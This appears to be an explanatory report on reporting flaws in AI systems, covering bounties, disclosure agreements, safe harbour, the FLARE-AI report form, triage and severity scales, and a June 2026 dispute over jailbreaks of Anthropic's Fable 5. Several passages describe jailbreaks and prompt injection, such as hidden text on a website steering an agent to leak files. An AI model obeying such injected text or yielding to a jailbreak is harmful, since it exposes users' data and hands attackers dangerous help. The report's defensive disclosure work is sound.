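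When OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, it reduced the incentive to delay reports in the hope of a higher reward. It applied the new rates to reports it hadn't yet paid for and, according to Pogorelec, paid the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. This was sensible, but someone paid 31 days earlier got nothing extra and might wait next time. Promising in advance to top up any reward from the previous six months would reassure reporters more, but it would cost more.

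Differences between rewards also steer people away from some harms. OpenAI can pay four times as much for an ordinary critical security flaw as for the most valuable safety flaw, before any bonuses. At Google, an attack that changes a victim's data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search, but $15,000 in a standard one such as AI Studio, according to SecurityWeek. That difference is easy to defend because more people use the flagship products, but paying nothing for a report of a dangerous medical answer is much harder to defend. Skilled testers will probably spend their time elsewhere, and the developer will hear about such answers only from users who happen to notice them.

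Many of these users also belong to the groups that the failures affect. A disabled person who explains why a chatbot's description of her is insulting gives the developer knowledge it would otherwise have to buy from a consultant. Under OpenAI's older rules on Bugcrowd, she could report the problem only through a form, without pay, while people who reported technical flaws could earn thousands of dollars.

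Some people will happily report a bad answer for nothing, and paying for every click on a report button would be excessive. The case for payment is stronger when a company asks members of a group to search for failures over several days. Paying them by the hour would be fairer than offering prizes, because careful work can show that a product has few faults, and prizes would not pay for that work. Hourly pay would also avoid rewarding the most alarming reports. A bounty could still add a prize for an exceptional finding.

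### Non-disclosure agreements

The non-disclosure agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological bounties are broad. OpenAI's agreement for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Under Anthropic's terms, participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed.

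A published method for extracting weapons information could help an attacker immediately and might also work on other companies' models. The test questions could show an attacker what the company considers most dangerous. Secrecy about fixed jailbreaks is also partly justified, because a developer can rarely be certain that a fix blocks every variation.

Critics object that secrecy deprives the public and other developers of useful knowledge. If a company fixes a jailbreak and nobody may discuss it, researchers can't check the fix or learn how the safeguard failed. As worded, Anthropic's agreement also seems to cover jailbreaks that the company rejects as insufficiently detailed, so a participant could go unpaid and still be barred from publishing. Academics have more reason than most to object, since they need publications.

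Experience in software security suggests that published reports help other testers. In the study by Akgul and colleagues, 18 of the 24 interviewees learned from other people's reports, and hunters rated access to published bugs as one of the most useful features of a bounty platform. They cared much less about whether a particular programme allowed publication. A company could therefore forbid publication without losing many participants, but the field as a whole would have fewer reports to learn from.

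Google plans to publish reports that earn at least $10,000 from its main bounty programme. It will wait until at least 30 days after the fix and seven days after notifying the researcher of the reward. Researchers can remain anonymous and suggest edits. The policy excludes special events that may involve unreleased products. It would be unwise to publish full biological jailbreaks on the same schedule, since 30 days after a fix may be too soon to know whether close variations still work.

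A compromise would be to keep the prompts and dangerous answers secret but publish a summary after a fixed period. The summary could state which models were affected, what type of safeguard failed, when the problem was reported and whether the fix passed later tests. Reporters should also be free to publish rejected findings after the company has had a chance to object to specific dangerous details. An independent body could settle disputes over the most dangerous jailbreaks, since the company has an interest in hiding embarrassing ones.

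### Safe harbour and the law

A person who tests a chatbot without permission may break its terms of service, even with good intentions. Cohen and Sherrets point out in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that companies often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that broad readings of these terms can deter researchers. For example, a ban on automatic data collection could cover someone who writes a short program to ask the same medical question 40 times. HackerOne sells bounty services, so it benefits from more testing, but the concern is reasonable.

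Akgul and colleagues interviewed 24 software bug hunters. Sixteen considered programmes without safe harbour risky, and six would avoid them. Eight recalled cases of legal action against hunters. Yet hunters rated legal threats among the least important challenges they faced, possibly because most programmes they used already offered protection.

People who test AI models may have more reason to fear losing their accounts than being sued. An automated filter can't distinguish a researcher's request for help with a weapon from a criminal's, so the company may ban the researcher before anyone reads her explanation. A useful safe harbour therefore has to cover bans and give people a quick way to appeal.

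Some companies already protect testers. OpenAI's older rules on Bugcrowd extended safe harbour to research on model behaviour, even though the company didn't pay for it. Testers had to use their own accounts, report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. They lost protection if they made threats or demanded something in return for a report. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's newer safety programme follows the rules of its security programme, with some additions, so the protection probably applies there too.

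A company's promise not to sue a tester doesn't stop anyone else from suing her, or a prosecutor from bringing charges. Suppose she puts hidden text on a shopping website to see whether OpenAI's agent will obey it. Even if OpenAI promises not to sue her, the website's owner still could. OpenAI's safety programme requires tests of connections between its agents and other services to comply with those services' terms, so the tester has to check them.

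Another worry is that US copyright law restricts people from bypassing technical measures that protect software. HackerOne supported an exemption for good-faith AI research, but the Librarian of Congress declined to grant one in October 2024. HackerOne has also urged the Justice Department to extend its protections for good-faith security research to AI research, according to Cohen and Sherrets. Testing a model for bias or dangerous medical advice doesn't always count as security research, so existing protections may not cover it. In the United States, people who test chatbots still seem to depend largely on individual companies' promises.

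The main argument against a broad safe harbour is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Companies can deal with this by asking people to register an account before testing sensitive subjects and limiting protection to that account. Anthropic does something similar by giving accepted participants separate access to a model for authorised testing only. Registration would be excessive for someone checking whether a chatbot gives bad advice about salt. A public promise not to ban people for testing ordinary subjects in good faith would be enough, provided the company honours it.

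### Why developers may not want reports

Reports can create legal risks for developers as well as reporters. Suppose a pharmacist tells a company in March that its chatbot recommends bromide as a replacement for table salt, and in June a user follows that advice and poisons himself. If he sues, his lawyer can argue that the company knew about the danger and did nothing. A cautious company might therefore prefer not to invite reports that it can't act on quickly.

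But refusing reports doesn't remove the danger, and a court might look unfavourably on a company that deliberately avoided learning about it. A record showing that staff read the report, tested the answer and added a warning could help the company's defence. The weight a court would give either argument depends on the country and the facts. The risk is greatest for companies that collect many reports and ignore them, so a developer should match the size of its programme to the number of reports its staff can handle.

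A bounty with a six-figure top reward attracts favourable headlines even if the company rarely pays close to that amount, but the findings can attract much less favourable ones. Companies therefore have a reason to offer and advertise a high maximum reward, keep the findings secret and say little about typical payments. Publishing the median reward and the share of reports accepted would give potential reporters a more realistic picture.

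Staff time can cost more than rewards. For example, a hypothetical company that receives 200 reports and takes two hours to check each one, at $80 an hour, spends $32,000 before paying any rewards. The problem is real in software security, where machine-written reports led Google to pause part of one bounty. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* reports that Intel also suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000, and that machine-written reports are the suspected but unconfirmed cause. Higher rewards can increase the cost of checking by attracting more invalid reports along with the good ones.

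OpenAI's 15% bonus for high-quality security reports shifts some of the work of gathering evidence to the reporter. This is fair to professionals who already keep careful records, but ordinary users may be unable to produce the same evidence. If a company required detailed proof before reading a report, and not just before paying a bonus, it would save staff time but lose many reports from the people whom the failures harm.

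## Designing the report form and routing reports

Each extra question on a report form makes some people give up, but it also gives staff more information to work with. Suppose 1,000 people open a form. With six questions, perhaps 400 finish it and staff can act on a quarter of their reports. With 30 questions, perhaps 120 finish it and staff can act on three quarters. Staff would then have to read 400 reports to find 100 usable ones with the short form, and 120 to find 90 with the long one. These figures are invented, and a real organiser would also need to know who gives up.

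Apple has also received the kind of machine-written reports that led Google to pause part of a bounty. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported* describes how Apple responded by limiting the number of bug reports each researcher can submit. The limit stopped an Italian start-up from reporting a serious flaw in macOS, though Apple later contacted the company. A longer form would do little to reduce machine-written reports, since a language model can fill in 30 fields as easily as six.

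### The survey of 12 reporting systems

For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues examined the forms of 12 of the most prominent reporting systems between July 2025 and January 2026, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty. They recorded each system's rules and the information it collects. In the summer of 2025 they also asked 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers, to comment on prototypes of a new form. Experts who report flaws wanted fewer questions, while those who receive reports wanted more detail.

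| System | Compulsory fields | Total fields | Kinds of information collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates software repairs between vendors | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
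| MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI, the researchers' own form | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

The number of fields is only a rough guide to the effort involved. OpenAI's security form has about half as many fields as its content form but gathers more kinds of information, presumably because one text box can cover several questions. FLARE-AI does best in the last column, which is unsurprising because its designers also wrote the list of kinds of information.

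Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine offer a route to publication, and eight have a process for sharing reports or coordinating with other organisations. The researchers grouped the weaknesses they found into five problems:

- Reporters struggle to find the right channel and to learn whether they can stay anonymous or what will happen to their report.
- The systems accept different kinds of failure and classify them in incompatible ways.
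- Many forms leave out details that staff need. Most collect the model's name, but not its version or how the reporter reached it. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public.
- Reports rarely travel between organisations in a format that software can read, and there is little evidence that developers share them with competitors.
- Few systems explain what to do with material that is illegal to possess.

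### FLARE-AI step by step

FLARE-AI is an online form for reporting flaws in any company's AI system, and its code is public. A reporter first answers three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the ordinary process stops.

The other two answers sort the report into one of four types. If harm has occurred, the report is classed as a security incident when there is a possible attacker and as a real-world incident when there isn't. If no harm has occurred yet, a possible attacker makes it a vulnerability. Without one, it is a *hazard*, the safety engineering term for conditions that may lead to an incident. The bromide case would be a real-world incident. The question about bad intent is hard to answer because a malicious person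 could find a use for almost any flaw.

Later questions on the form depend on earlier answers. Someone who reports a dangerous diet tip isn't asked about an attacker's methods, and someone who selects psychological harm then chooses from narrower options such as harassment. Reporters rate severity for individuals and for society separately, because a flattering answer may do little harm to one person but a lot across millions of people.

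Longpre and colleagues' report form has six compulsory fields: a reporter identifier, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of harm and the time. They made contact details optional after experts objected that requiring them would deter anonymous reports, so the identifier presumably doesn't have to be a name. Reporters who don't know which model they used can answer "unknown".

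In the last step, the reporter downloads the report and can choose who else should receive it. The file uses JSON, a text format that gives every entry a software-readable label. A program can find the affected model, suggest its developer as a recipient, and convert the rest into a particular database's format. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy by default, so a reporter can also send the file herself.

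### What is untested, and who has adopted it

Nobody seems to have tested whether FLARE-AI leads more people to report or helps staff sort reports faster, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. They claim, plausibly but without figures, that fewer people give up when the form shows only relevant questions. Security researchers tried the prototypes by reporting flaws they had found earlier, which is better evidence that experts can use the form than that a patient would finish it. A fair test would randomly send half of the people who want to report something to a developer's existing form and half to the new one, then count the reports from each that staff could act on.

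There is little evidence that FLARE-AI has been adopted since June 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, said on 1 July that the demo delivered reports to only a few organisations. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* names one connection, to the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate software repairs. The project doesn't appear to have published how many reports anyone has received. Specialists cited in El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* warn that FLARE-AI will need to filter out irrelevant reports and get the backing of bodies with enough authority to validate cases.

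A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), might eventually supply some of that backing. It would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to set up voluntary reporting of AI flaws. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously, but the full House doesn't seem to have voted on it. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw almost as FLARE-AI does, and calls for a national database and attention to machine-readable formats. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the office of Rep. Deborah Ross, one of the sponsors, describes a channel for developers to disclose flaws in their own models, whereas the amendment also involves academia and civil society, and neither mentions ordinary users.

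### What a usable report contains

A report of a harmful output should let someone who wasn't there repeat the exchange and understand the danger.

| Item | Why staff need it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Otherwise they may test a version that behaves differently |
| Access route, such as the website, an app or another company's product | Each route can add its own instructions and filters |
| Settings | Temperature, memory, web search and custom instructions can all change an answer |
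| Full conversation, word for word | Earlier messages affect later answers, and so can small differences in wording |
| Date, time and time zone | Staff can look for the exchange in their logs and work out which version was running |
| Number of attempts and failures | A failure in one of two tries needs a much smaller test than a failure in one of 200 |
| Claimed harm | Staff may not see the danger without the reporter's knowledge |

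Longpre and Appel recommend that reports of harmful outputs include how often the failure occurs, though the number of attempts needed to measure this depends on how rare the failure is.

Someone who presses a report button shouldn't have to type most of this information, because the product already has it. A public form can't access it, so several developers asked the FLARE-AI team for a way to link a report to the original session. Reporters should describe what they saw and let the developer work out the cause. Academics who commented on the prototypes pointed out that an outsider often can't know whether training data or hidden instructions produced an answer.

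A missing item shouldn't disqualify a report. The doctors in the bromide case had no transcript, but they could have named the product, the approximate date and the poisoning. That would have been enough for OpenAI to start testing its models with questions about salt.

### A sample report

In an invented case, a patient with rheumatoid arthritis tells a pharmacist in Ohio that a chatbot advised him to take methotrexate every day. Patients normally take it once a week for this disease. He hasn't started the tablets yet. The pharmacist asks the chatbot the same question and fills in a report form.

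| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm already caused? | No |
| Possible use by someone with bad intent? | Unlikely |
| Child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Model and version | ExampleChat. The app shows no version number |
| Access route | Android app, free account |
| Settings | Memory and web search off, no custom instructions. The app doesn't show the temperature |
| Date and time | 14 September 2026, 9:10 to 10:05 a.m., US Eastern time |
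| Exact question | "I've been prescribed methotrexate 10 mg for rheumatoid arthritis. How often do I take it?" |
| False statement | "Take 10 mg once a day, at about the same time each day." |
| Attempts and failures | 20 new conversations with the same question. Three recommended a daily dose, 16 a weekly dose, and one gave no schedule |
| Correct answer and source | Once a week, according to the prescribing information |
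| Claimed harm | A patient who followed the advice would take seven times the intended amount each week, which can fatally damage the bone marrow |
| Evidence | Complete text of all 20 conversations |
| Already public or reported elsewhere? | No |
| Contact and sharing | Work e-mail. The developer may forward the report without the e-mail address |

The pharmacist left out the patient's conversation because it contained his medical history. She also left it out of the count, since it was her reason for testing and would have made the failure look more common. The app hides its version number, so the developer will have to identify the model from the time of the test.

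She could send the same report to ECRI, a patient safety non-profit. ECRI (2026) announced in August that its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service for the healthcare community, now specifically covers errors by AI tools in patient care. ECRI's staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found and can warn manufacturers and regulators. The doctors in the bromide case might also have used the service, although their patient had consulted ChatGPT at home rather than as part of his care.

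### Child sexual abuse material

Following the usual advice about evidence can be legally dangerous when an AI system produces child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. Longpre and colleagues warn that even possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal. They call these *strict-liability* cases, meaning that a person can be guilty without bad intent. Someone who saves the image, tries the prompt 20 more times and attaches the results to a report could be committing several offences while trying to help. The law differs between countries, so the safest course is to stop testing, avoid copying or forwarding anything, and ask a specialist body how to report it. In the United States this is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and in Britain it is the Internet Watch Foundation.

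Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database includes guidance on such material, though Google directs researchers to a separate process for illegal content. Child safety organisations advised the FLARE-AI team to separate the evidence from the flaw report. The reporter would send prompts and images only to the specialist body, following its instructions, and give FLARE-AI a report without them. Some experts also wanted to remove the free-text boxes, which would leave little more than the model's name and the fact that it poses this risk.

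The team's published design seems stricter, blocking these reports and referring people to the authorities. This protects reporters, but the developer may learn of the flaw late or not at all. A sanitised report would be more useful, provided the form had no place to attach a file or paste a prompt. Warnings also need to appear more than once, because a reporter may choose a category such as "harms to children" or "human rights" without thinking of the legal term.

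### People named in conversations

Conversations with chatbots often include details of other people's illnesses, quarrels and addresses, and those people haven't agreed to appear in a report. Longpre and colleagues describe software that scans free-text fields for personal information, and access rules that give developers the full technical details but limit incident databases to public information. Scanning will miss some identifying details that don't include a name, such as "the only dentist in our village". The paper also mentions only free-text fields, not attached files, where most transcripts would be.

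Reporters can replace names with labels such as "Patient A" before sending a transcript. They should mark every change and keep details that affect the correct answer, such as a patient's age in a question about doses. If a chatbot falsely accuses a named teacher of theft, removing the name may make the failure impossible to reproduce. The developer then needs the name, though it can be left out of a public database.

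Anonymous reporting involves a similar compromise. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) argues that a channel without identifying details would encourage engineers and whistleblowers to describe failures frankly. But staff can't ask an untraceable reporter which settings she used. A case number and a private page for messages would let staff ask such questions without requiring a name. Longpre and Appel recommend that developers let anonymous reporters follow progress in reproducing and fixing a flaw, and they consider an e-mail address alone inadequate for this.

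### Flaws in several developers' models

When a flaw affects several companies' products, the reporter usually has to tell each company separately. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Two products may fail in the same way because they run on the same model. Both the model's developer and the companies that built the products then need the report, since any of them might be able to fix the problem. A weakness shared by two separately trained models is harder for a reporter to establish. If the pharmacist finds the methotrexate error in a second chatbot, she should report separate counts for each, because a combined figure of 4 failures in 40 would hide the difference between 3 in 20 for one and 1 in 20 for the other.

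*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a 34-author paper that Longpre and Appel summarise, proposes an AI Disclosure Coordination Center to take over this work. Reporters would send it one standardised report. The centre would pass the report to everyone who might have to act, including training-data suppliers, developers, sites that host models, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. It would set the delay before publication for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend it. The paper also proposes bounties that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and template legal wording to protect good-faith researchers.

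FLARE-AI automates the forwarding part of this plan, but software can't easily judge who else has the flaw or settle a dispute about dates. CERT/CC can do some of that. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, coordinate disclosure with all the affected companies, as they already do for software flaws.

Sending a report to many recipients is risky for some flaws. If each of 12 recipients had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. That risk matters a great deal for a universal jailbreak, but hardly at all for the methotrexate error, which patients would benefit from hearing about. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, makes a useful distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal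 jailbreaks, and puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. A coordination centre would also hold reports of many unrepaired flaws in competing companies' models, so it would need good security and the trust of all those companies.

Most existing coordinators come from computer security. Gold Eagle, which the US government launched in July 2026, is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. CERT/CC probably would not treat a wrong methotrexate dose as a security matter, even if five chatbots gave it. For now, the pharmacist would probably have to write to all five companies herself.

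## Sorting reports by validity, novelty and severity

*Triage* means sorting reports by validity, novelty and severity to decide which to handle first. The pharmacist's report about methotrexate would arrive in the same queue as complaints about rude poems, machine-written claims of jailbreaks and requests for password resets. Staff can spend hours on a report that turns out to be unfounded, or dismiss one that was correct.

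### Six questions in order

It makes sense to start with the questions that take the least work to answer, so that most reports never reach the ones that take more. The table shows how an imaginary company handles the methotrexate report.

| Step | Question | The methotrexate report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the programme accept this kind of failure? | Not in the bounty, so staff move it to the safety team's queue |
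| Completeness | Could a stranger repeat the exchange? | Yes. Only the model version is missing, and the time of the test reveals it |
| Plausibility | Could the product have written this, and would it do harm? | The logs contain the 20 conversations, and a medical adviser confirms the weekly dose |
| Novelty | Does the company already know? | One user had pressed thumbs-down on a similar answer without giving a reason, so the report is new |
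| Severity | How bad could it be, and for how many people? | An overdose could kill, and many patients take the drug |
| Ownership | Who can change something, and by when? | The team that maintains the health filters, with a first reply due in three days |

Before sorting reports, someone should skim each one for signs of immediate danger. If the checks are done in strict order, a report of a lethal answer could wait a week while people argue about whether it is in scope. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its models, Anthropic promises that a team will watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe class of jailbreak, it says it will begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

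Companies that pay for reports can require them to be complete. Anthropic's security bounty, for example, gives no reward for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem. Staff should still ask for the missing detail before closing such a report, since the reporter may have it.

Reports easily get lost when they are being assigned to an owner. Anthropic's Responsible Disclosure Policy directs jailbreaks and other safety issues to an e-mail address, and security vulnerabilities to a form on HackerOne. Some reports belong in both places. For example, a prompt injection that makes an agent leak files may need work from both the product engineers and the model team. One named person should own the whole report, because otherwise each team may assume the other is dealing with it.

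### When two reports describe the same flaw

Two reports of a software bug are duplicates if they trace back to the same faulty code. Harmful model outputs can rarely be traced to specific lines of code, and comparing the wording of prompts is a poor substitute because very different prompts can expose the same fault. For example, "How often do I take it?" and "Make me a pill calendar for the month" might both lead a model to wrongly recommend a daily dose of methotrexate for the same underlying reason.

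*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how researchers at FAR.AI, a research non-profit, collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, built software to combine them, and ran 1,500 of the resulting attacks against each of four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. They found 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks of xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a company treated each combination as a new finding, it could owe 448 rewards for mixtures of about 60 known techniques, but treating them all as one finding would probably cause it to miss several separate weaknesses.

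The most useful test is whether a single repair stops both prompts. The difficulty is that a repair may take weeks, and reporters want an answer sooner. The following rules would be workable:

- Staff provisionally group reports that concern the same product and version, get past the same safeguard in the same way and lead to the same kind of harm.
- Once a repair is ready, staff run every prompt in the group against it. Any prompt that still works becomes a separate report, dated from the day it arrived.
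- The first report that staff can reproduce takes priority, even if a vaguer one came earlier.
- A later report earns credit for whatever it adds, such as a second subject or another affected model.

Suppose Ana writes on Monday that she has "broken the filter" but includes no prompt. Ben sends a complete report on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Chloe sends a differently worded prompt that defeats the same filter and also works on a second subject. Ben has priority because his was the first complete report, and Chloe gets partial credit for the second subject. If her prompt still works after the repair that stops Ben's, the company owes her the rest of the credit.

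The repair test fails if the repair is too broad. A filter that blocked every question about medicines would stop thousands of unrelated prompts, so reports about them would all look like duplicates. Staff should apply the test only to repairs that don't block ordinary questions.

Duplicate reports are also evidence that a flaw is easy to find. If three people independently find the same jailbreak within a week, an attacker can probably find it too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) offers some support from software security, reporting that Anthropic increasingly sees different AI models rediscover the same bugs. From January 2027, the company will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing the serious bugs it reports to others.

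### Scoring severity

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. The basic score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with the damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the damage to all three is "none", the score is 0. A model's wrong advice about methotrexate could kill someone, but it would score 0 under CVSS because it reveals no secrets, alters no data and takes no service offline.

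CVSS has drawn criticism even for software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the score ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and how exposed the affected system is. The US government's cybersecurity agency has replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision tree that takes such facts into account. Any single-number scale that replaces CVSS for harmful outputs will probably mislead in some of the same ways.

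Six factors seem more suitable for harmful outputs:

- the harm if someone acts on the output
- the help it adds beyond public sources
- the breadth of subjects affected
- the skill needed to obtain it
- the failure rate
- the number of people exposed

How often a model fails matters more in some reports than in others. Someone who wants to misuse a model can try again after a refusal. If a jailbreak works 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, so a low failure rate offers little protection. A patient asking for medical advice usually asks once, so halving the failure rate roughly halves the harm.

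How much an output adds to public sources matters a great deal when judging weapons instructions. It is irrelevant to a wrong drug dose, which is dangerous because it differs from those sources. For mistakes like this, a rough estimate of the number of people harmed is more informative. Suppose 2,000 people a month ask the chatbot how often to take methotrexate, 15% of them are wrongly told to take it daily, and 2% of those follow the advice despite the label on the box. That would be six overdoses a month. The 2,000 and the 2% are guesses, but even one overdose every two months would put the report near the top of the queue.

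*SceneJailEval*, a framework for judging jailbreaks, also replaces uniform criteria with separate rules for 14 types of scenario, and it lets organisations add their own. Separate rules take longer to write, and they make it harder to compare a report about a dangerous dose with one about a cyberattack. A company still has to decide which to fix first, so someone senior will have to compare them without a formula.

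### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about the severity of a jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that screen requests and answers separately from the model.

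The first public claim of a Fable 5 jailbreak came from a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after the release he announced on X that he had "liberated" the model. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said were Fable 5's internal instructions.

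Anthropic replied that he had overcome the model's own refusals, which has long been possible with nearly all language models, but not the classifiers, so this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It added that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the classifiers to obtain truly dangerous material.

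Outsiders can't check the claim about which model wrote the answers, because only Anthropic has the logs. The claim is plausible, since Fable 5 hands sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, although Anthropic didn't offer this as the explanation. Triage staff should establish which model produced an answer before deciding what it proves.

Amazon researchers made a more consequential claim. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the government's letter didn't explain its security concern. Anthropic couldn't immediately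 verify its users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Anthropic then tested whether Amazon's finding gave attackers anything new. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that Amazon had reached a borderline area that the classifiers block only as a precaution, and that the work was routine defence.

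Katie Moussouris, who helped create some of the first bug bounties, told Techzine that she was the only outside expert to have read the report and that no jailbreak had occurred. More than a hundred security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it was also working with Amazon and the government, either of which could have repeated the tests. Moussouris's support is valuable because she read the evidence, which the public still can't do. The case that the finding was minor is therefore fairly strong, but the claim that it wasn't a jailbreak is weaker, because Anthropic concedes that its classifiers were supposed to block this. "Valid, low severity" would have been a better verdict on Amazon's finding than "not a jailbreak", and it might also have suited some of Pliny's screenshots.

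Anthropic trained a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the method Amazon reported, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in tests published four weeks later, but it used known techniques and tested the model with the new classifier in place, so the results don't show what the June version would have allowed.

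Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a shared way to describe jailbreak severity. It opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A shared scale might have helped in June, but only if the government had been willing to explain its concern.

### Anthropic's severity scale

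The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. The lowest, CJS-0, is for jailbreaks that are merely informational, and the highest, CJS-4, is for critical ones, with low, medium and high in between. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
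| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or easy to find |

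If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is classed as informational. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a fix is unlikely soon or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

Anthropic rates jailbreaks on a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Its examples of the two ends are database hacking copied from common tutorials (CJS-0) and a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack (CJS-4) (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

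Reports between these extremes are a better test of the scale. Suppose a tester spends two months on a method that gets a model to find one serious, unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of servers. The method works on nothing else and needs constant expert guidance, and she tells only the company. Her report might get the highest score for capability gain, but zero for breadth and discoverability and very little for ease. The total would be well below the maximum, even though the flaw could be disastrous if attackers used it. Anthropic anticipated this and lists a new critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, so the reviewer would have to use judgement to correct the result.

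The methotrexate report would get CJS-0, since a wrong dose gives an attacker no new capability. The scale was designed for cyberattacks, and a company that used it to rank every report would put a potentially fatal answer at the bottom. Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's test results are right, even though it led to the withdrawal of two models.

The baseline for capability gain changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This moving baseline directs effort towards jailbreaks that give attackers something new. But it also makes a jailbreak less severe when a competitor releases a poorly protected model with the same abilities. If every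 company's model had the same weakness, each company could rate it as informational and wait for the others to act.

The bounty programme 0DIN takes nearly the opposite approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that rises with the number of models and vendors affected, the range of subjects and the danger of the outputs. A jailbreak that worked on every model would score highly for breadth at 0DIN, but Anthropic might judge that it adds little to what attackers can already do. 0DIN's measure seems better for deciding whom to warn, and Anthropic's for estimating how much a single repair would achieve.

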